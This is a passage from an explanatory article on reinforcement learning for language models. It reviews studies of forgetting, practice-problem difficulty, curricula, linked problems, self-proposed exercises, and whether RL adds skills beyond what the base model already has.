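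Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves a model's other skills better in environments that show it more information at each turn and require longer plans. A typical Sokoban state took up 3,114 characters of text, compared with 1,572 for the household game. The evidence about planning is weaker because attempts were similar in length, averaging 44 steps in Sokoban and 42 in the household game. The study compared only four environments, so many other differences between them could explain the ranking. The researchers call this evidence indicative.

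They tested the first idea directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw in half of its training attempts. This raised seven of nine scores in the other environments, which supports a causal effect. But eight of the nine scores were still lower than before reinforcement learning, so the added details mostly reduced the harm from training.

Other games have produced gains. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, and trained two more copies on 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems. They tested all of them on 3,100 problems from 31 tasks in Reasoning Gym, with three attempts at each. The tasks covered areas such as algebra, geometry, graphs and puzzles. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, the accuracies were:

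| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

So training on games carried over to problems that require a single written answer. Its lead over mathematics training is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points, but it accounts only for the choice of test problems, so another training run could change the order. Mathematics training led when the limit was 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and neither clearly led at 16,000. The games also provided new situations throughout training, while the copy trained on mathematics reused the same 100 problems.

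Part of the gain came from finishing more answers within the 32,000-token limit. The base model hit the limit in 22.6% of answers, compared with 6.5% after training on games, and the base model's answers were much longer on average. If the trained model got slightly under half of the extra finished answers right, they would account for the whole gain of 7.4 points. Learning to reason more briefly is useful, but it is different from learning a new way to solve problems.

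Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change on less closely related benchmarks. Accuracy on seven sets of recent competition mathematics problems went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two collections of real software repairs, one score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% and the other rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, and neither change was statistically significant. A gain on a large collection of short puzzles may therefore be weak evidence of improvement in mathematics competitions or work on real programs.

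### Why a model's own text causes less forgetting

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting, since all 12 cross-environment scores in the agent experiment fell, though it tends to cause less than supervised fine-tuning on outside text. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) examined why. Cheng and colleagues cite later work by Howard Chen and others that identifies on-policy data as a major factor.

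One reason follows from the mathematics of the KL divergence. Many different policies could answer a problem correctly every time. For any such policy q, the distance from the base policy p₀ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0^{+}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P}$$

P is the base model's chance of answering correctly, and p₀⁺ is the base policy with its wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. The second part is the same for every q, and the first part is zero only when q equals p₀⁺. The smallest possible change therefore keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. If the model is right 25% of the time, that change is 2 bits.

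Reinforcement learning pushes the model roughly in this direction, because it samples correct answers in proportion to how often the model already writes them. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards whatever the teacher wrote. If the base model would write the teacher's solution once in a million attempts, learning to give only that solution means a change of about 20 bits. Much of that change may be in wording or layout, but it alters weights the model uses for everything else.

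Cheng and colleagues theorise that supervised fine-tuning favours only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, while reinforcement learning favours every strategy that works on the training problems. If two methods both work but the teacher always uses the first, the supervised model learns not to use the second. Without a KL penalty, they predict that reinforcement learning also narrows the model's range of strategies, favouring the successful ones that the base model already used most.

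Huan and colleagues found that token probabilities shifted much less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, on both reasoning and other tasks. But on the conversation and common-sense tasks, the average shift in internal activity was almost the same (36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for supervised fine-tuning), although the two models' scores were 32 points apart. The size of this internal shift is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model has forgotten.

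Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own text. Large differences in learning rate between the two methods are common. A fair test of forgetting would train with each method until the gain on the training task is the same, then compare how much performance drops on other tasks.

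Supervised fine-tuning on a task can also help a model keep that skill when it later trains on another task. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a model that had learned to use the shop only through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Training that model on Sokoban cut its success in the shop from 34.4% to 15.0%. The model whose supervised fine-tuning had included the shop fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The protection didn't extend to Sokoban, which the supervised data had left out. After training in the shop, the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's stayed at about 13%.

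### Lost skills and changed habits

Some apparent forgetting is a change in how the model answers. In one tool-use problem, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls. The base model made one correct call to the tool. The trained model could still choose the right tool and made the same call, but it then kept writing, made up further exchanges with the tool and repeated the request, which counted as a failure.

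The scores of zero after supervised fine-tuning must be interpreted with similar care. HaluEval asks whether an answer contains false information, and the model must reply "Yes" or "No". A model that had forgotten everything and guessed would be right about half the time, so a score of 0% means the checker was not getting usable replies. On some other benchmarks, the models could write at most 4,096 tokens, which might have cut off a model that had learned to reason at length.

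Other losses are errors in the judgment itself. In another HaluEval question, the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, and the proposed answer was that the magazine *First for Women* had started earlier. The base model correctly marked the answer as false. After reinforcement learning, Qwen followed the required format exactly but accepted the answer.

A trainer can check whether a model has lost a skill or just stopped using it by default by testing it again with an example of the expected answer in the prompt, a higher token limit and many attempts per question. If the score returns to its old level, the model still has the skill. If the score stays low, the model probably needs further training on the lost task.

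## Training choices that decide whether a skill is added

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does during training, because the weights don't change when every attempt in a group fails. Whether a run adds a skill therefore depends on how the trainer gets the first successes, through the choice of practice problems or earlier training.

### The cost of a first success

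If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one correct attempt is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{16} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6%, the same odds as in the example of guessing the year of an obscure event. Larger groups don't avoid the expense, because even a 50% chance of one success requires 693 attempts.

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, about 7%. Most of these problems contributed almost nothing throughout ordinary training, though guidance from a teacher could make them useful. *POPE* (2026) also uses outside guidance to get a model started on hard problems.

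A problem labeled "unsolvable" after 64 failed attempts may still be within the model's ability. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts, yet 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The model can also learn to solve a problem without ever succeeding on it during training, because practice on other problems changes the same weights.

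### Easier problems and partial credit

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several remedies on a graph-search task that the model initially could not solve. Some methods rewarded intermediate progress, some encouraged more varied attempts, and others tried to identify which steps deserved credit. None of them got the model to start learning. Adding easier versions of the task did, with no change to the algorithm, and the model eventually solved the hard version too. The researchers wrote their own code for several of the methods because no official versions existed, so implementation may explain some of the failures.

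Training on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones because gains on single steps multiply over a long task. Suppose an easy problem needs two correct choices, a hard one needs ten, and the model makes each choice correctly 40% of the time. It solves the easy problem in 16% of attempts and the hard one in about 0.01%. If practice on easy problems raises the rate for each choice to 80%, the model solves the hard one in 11% of attempts, and 84% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success.

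Partial credit worked in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), on programming tasks for which the model initially wrote no fully correct programs. The researchers first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. If four programs pass 1, 1, 1 and 3 of 10 tests, GRPO gives the best one an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only correct program in the group.

The model soon stopped improving with this reward, when fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. But even at a success rate of 0.5%, about 8% of groups of 16 programs contain at least one correct program. The researchers then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test, and the model learned the tasks.

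Partial credit probably helps only when a better score means the attempt is closer to a solution. A program that passes more tests often contains more of the right procedure. But in a graph search, a path can look promising for several steps and still never reach the goal.

Easier problems and partial credit don't show the model a worked solution, so they are better tests of learning from its own attempts than methods that use a teacher.

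### How hard the practice problems should be

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled every stage of training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems. Each problem described quantities that depended on one another, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

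Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with up to ten operations, this raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, which had almost no room to rise because the base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts.

Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, increased pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the pre-training range.

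Charlie Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems the model fails in one attempt but solves within many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. They also argue that Yue and colleagues found no increase in coverage because pre-training had already covered ordinary mathematics and programming well. That can't be the whole explanation, since ProRL's base model left hundreds of questions unsolved and ProRL solved few of them.

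The recommendation also isn't a reason to discard every problem without a success in the initial sample. In the factual recall experiments in *Beyond Reasoning*, most of the gain came from questions that the base model had failed 128 times, probably because a few correct answers appeared during training.

### How much earlier exposure a skill needs

Charlie Zhang and colleagues also varied how much a model had seen of a new context before reinforcement learning. A context is the setting of a word problem, such as a zoo or a school, and problems in different contexts can use the same arithmetic. In pre-training, the models saw problems of every length in a familiar context, but only two-operation problems in the new one. Half of the reinforcement learning problems then came from the new context and had up to 20 operations.

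When 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data came from the new context, reinforcement learning did not produce transfer to it. With 1%, the models learned to solve even the 20-operation problems. The examples could be very simple, but the models needed enough of them to start succeeding.

The 1% threshold shouldn't be applied directly to large language models. In this experiment, 1% of the pre-training data was roughly 100 million tokens, but 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3-Base would be 148 billion, far more than most specialised subjects could supply. The relevant quantity is probably how well the model learned the basic operations, which depends on the number and quality of examples as well as their share of the data.

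A trainer can supply missing exposure through mid-training, a stage of next-token training on selected data between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In the same study, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, using the same amount of compute. Using 20% of the compute for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems just beyond the pre-training range, while using 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

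### A curriculum with help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined problem selection with worked solutions. At the start of each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it did not solve within 256. A teacher model wrote solutions to these twenty problems. The researchers used the solutions for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model with GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current ability.

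The table averages their pass@256 results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

| Model | Before | Plain reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, coverage rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with plain reinforcement learning. The results of plain reinforcement learning varied widely between models, from a loss of 15 points for Llama to a gain of 14 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, plain training produced most of the curriculum's gain in coverage and higher single-attempt accuracy on two of the three benchmarks.

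Only the curriculum included a teacher's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that ordering problems by difficulty caused the improvement. Solutions to even 20 problems a round could introduce a useful way of reasoning. A fairer comparison would give both models the same solutions, then train one on problems ordered by difficulty and the other on problems in random order.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model, which learned to write long reasoning, solved none of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and five within 256 attempts. In the attention-head study, a slightly smaller model distilled from R1 scored 40% on the same contest with single attempts. A limit on answer length may have cut off many attempts. If so, learning to finish sooner would look like an increase in coverage.

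Cai and colleagues also count individual problems across the five models. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that they had solved became unsolved. These counts need checking, because the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its benchmark scores imply about 53.

### Joining easy problems into harder ones

As a model improves, more of its practice problems become too easy to teach it anything. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems. The model soon solved about 75% of them on every attempt, leaving only about 3,000 useful problems. By then, just 5% produced no correct attempts, so problems that were too easy were a bigger obstacle than problems that were too hard.

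Researchers made harder problems by linking existing ones, so that the model has to solve the first problem to find a number missing from the second. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The linked version calls that sum X, replaces a 1 in a second problem with Y, and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The reward still depends only on the final answer, but it encourages correct work on the first problem. Only 0.43% of the attempts that the researchers examined reached the right final answer after getting the first one wrong.

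The link between the problems proved important. With about 12,000 practice problems in each run, the 4-billion-weight model achieved these average scores on six mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks:

| Practice problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems placed side by side | 24.8% |
| Linked pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
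| Linked pairs | 30.3% |
| Linked triples | 29.8% |

Practising on the original problems, then pairs, then triples raised the average score from 28.1% to 36.4%, though part of that gain may come from the extra training. Xu and colleagues controlled for this better in a separate test. They started from a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 problems it solved every time. Further training on these problems, with up to 32 attempts at each to find a mistake, raised the model's average score from 22.2% to 22.6%. Training on linked versions of the same problems raised it to 24.9%.

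The researchers then tested models on linked triples after training on either the original problems or pairs. Accuracy was higher after training on pairs for all four sizes of model:

| Model | Trained on original problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice on pairs of invented functions had also helped a model combine three, but these results involve real mathematics problems. They don't show whether the models got better at linking the parts of a problem or at answering each part reliably. If the parts were equally difficult and independent, raising accuracy on each part from 74% to 89% could explain the smallest model's gain. All of the scores are averages over single attempts, so they also don't show whether coverage increased.

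### Teaching several approaches first

A model may need several ways of solving a problem before reinforcement learning can choose among them. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) produced these using strategies from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or breaking a problem into parts.

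Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions for each pairing of a school-level problem with a strategy. The researchers kept those with the right answer and used a reward model to choose the one that best followed the strategy. They fine-tuned the model on up to 64 different solutions per problem, then applied GRPO. The model wrote all the solutions, but the prompts included descriptions and worked examples of each strategy, so the training used outside information about methods.

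A calculation in the paper suggests why variety could help. If the model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε, rewarding that token changes its probability by about

$$\eta A \varepsilon^2$$

where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. If N tokens share nearly all the probability equally, the change is about

$$\eta A\, \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The first change is 0.0001ηA when ε = 0.01, and the second is 0.1875ηA when there are four equally likely tokens. A penalty also shifts probability mainly to the other likely tokens, which may begin different approaches. The calculation covers only one choice and one update, so it can't be used to predict the result of a whole run.

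These are the average pass@64 scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| One round of STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 approaches per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 approaches per problem | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Most of the increase in coverage came from mid-training. Reinforcement learning then roughly preserved that increase, whereas the same reinforcement learning reduced coverage in the original model. This isn't evidence that the rewards made many new problems solvable.

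Variety in the solutions mattered more than the number of problems. RRV and colleagues fixed the total at 7,408 solutions and found that training on 16 approaches to each of 463 problems gave a relative improvement of about 7% over training on one solution to each of 7,408 problems. Training on varied solutions with wrong answers left the model below plain reinforcement learning on all six benchmarks.

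The model also seemed to learn to combine approaches. After mid-training with 16 approaches, it used more than one in 7 of its 30 AIME 2024 solutions (23.3%), and after reinforcement learning it did so in 17 (56.7%). The size of the change is uncertain because the sample is small and another language model labeled the solutions.

### Why AlphaGo Zero could start from random play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both programs began with random play, which shows that reinforcement learning can build great skill from almost none. However, they had advantages that language models usually lack.

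A game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so wins and losses stay mixed. If each side wins half the time, the chance that the same side wins all 16 games in a batch is only 0.003%. By contrast, a language model choosing tokens at random would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so all its attempts would receive the same score.

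The programs also searched ahead before each move, using the network's estimates of good moves and likely winners to guide the search. The search could find strong moves to which the network had initially assigned a low probability. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the winner. A 200-move game therefore provided hundreds of detailed training targets in addition to its result.

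Finally, the rules defined every legal move and determined the winner, so the programs could generate new positions indefinitely without anyone writing exercises or an answer key. Every position also came from the game they were being trained to play.

Ordinary RLVR has only weaker versions of these advantages. Trainers can choose problems that the model solves only some of the time, but a fixed collection eventually becomes too easy. GRPO compares the model's complete answers and doesn't search ahead for better steps. A program can generate unlimited arithmetic exercises or puzzles, but it can't generate unlimited tasks for most kinds of practical work.

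### A language model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) brought language models closer to self-play by having one model both write and solve programming exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. The model predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program from examples. Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so people don't have to supply solutions.

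The reward for proposing a problem depends on the share of attempts that solve it, s:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts per problem, the reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problem that is still solved at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

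Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though it trained only on programs. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems had a lower average, 48.6%, but scored higher on mathematics, at 41.6%.

Pre-training had already taught the model to write programs, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. "Zero data" refers only to the exercises used in reinforcement learning. The starting model mattered a great deal, since the same method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score only from 16.0% to 19.2%.

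Absolute Zero therefore provides the same mix of successes and failures as AlphaGo Zero, and a similar supply of checkable exercises, but only within one part of programming. It lacks AlphaGo Zero's search, which improved on the model's own answers. Its exercises may also become repetitive or irrelevant to the skills people want. Yang and colleagues warn that self-generated tasks help only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant.

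### From small models to the largest systems

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the study of earlier exposure used a model with only 100 million. A group of attempts that all fail produces no update, whatever the model's size. But a larger model may solve more problems at least occasionally, so fewer groups will fail completely, and it may have more of the basic skills that reinforcement learning can combine.

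Several results suggest that larger models benefit more. Absolute Zero's average gains were 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Xu and colleagues reported that training on all the linked pairs beat ordinary practice by 3.3, 3.7, 4.3 and 10.5 points as model size increased from 4 to 30 billion weights. The 10.5-point gap is partly due to the largest model doing unusually badly with ordinary practice. Even after training on linked problems, it scored below the 14-billion-weight model. Neither set of scores measures coverage.

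Runs are also hard to compare by number of steps, because the number of attempts per step varies. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, while the mathematics run by Cheng, Huang and colleagues lasted 200 steps of 8,192 attempts each, so R1-Zero made only about three times as many attempts in total. The models differed much more in size. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the other run used a model with 14 billion.

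DeepSeek disclosed how many attempts R1-Zero made and how its single-attempt accuracy changed during training. To find out whether the run added skills, researchers would need to sample both R1-Zero and its base model many times on new problems. DeepSeek has released both sets of weights, so an outside group with enough computing power could do this. When a developer keeps the base model private, only the developer can.

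The most useful comparison is between versions of a model saved immediately before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. Comparing a finished commercial system with an older base model would not be enough because, as with R1, other training may have come between them. The developer would also need to disclose any worked solutions used in the reinforcement learning run.

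### What a solved open problem can show

A system that solves an open mathematics problem is unlikely to have copied the complete proof from its training data, since no solution was known. A correct proof is therefore strong evidence of what the finished system can do, but it doesn't show where the ability came from. Pre-training may have supplied the necessary methods, reinforcement learning may have made the system better at combining them, or a search over many attempts may have found a rare success.

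A proof can be new to mathematics even if the base model would have found it with enough attempts, so whether training counts as adding the ability still depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

Open problems could still be an excellent test if a developer ran the base model on them as well as the trained one. A formal proof checker would rule out lucky guesses, even after a million attempts, and the base model could not have memorised a solution that didn't exist when its training data ended. The developer would have to include the problems that neither model solved, because successes alone don't show how often each model failed. Unless the developer publishes this comparison or describes the training in detail, a solved problem is evidence that the model has an ability, but not of where the ability came from.
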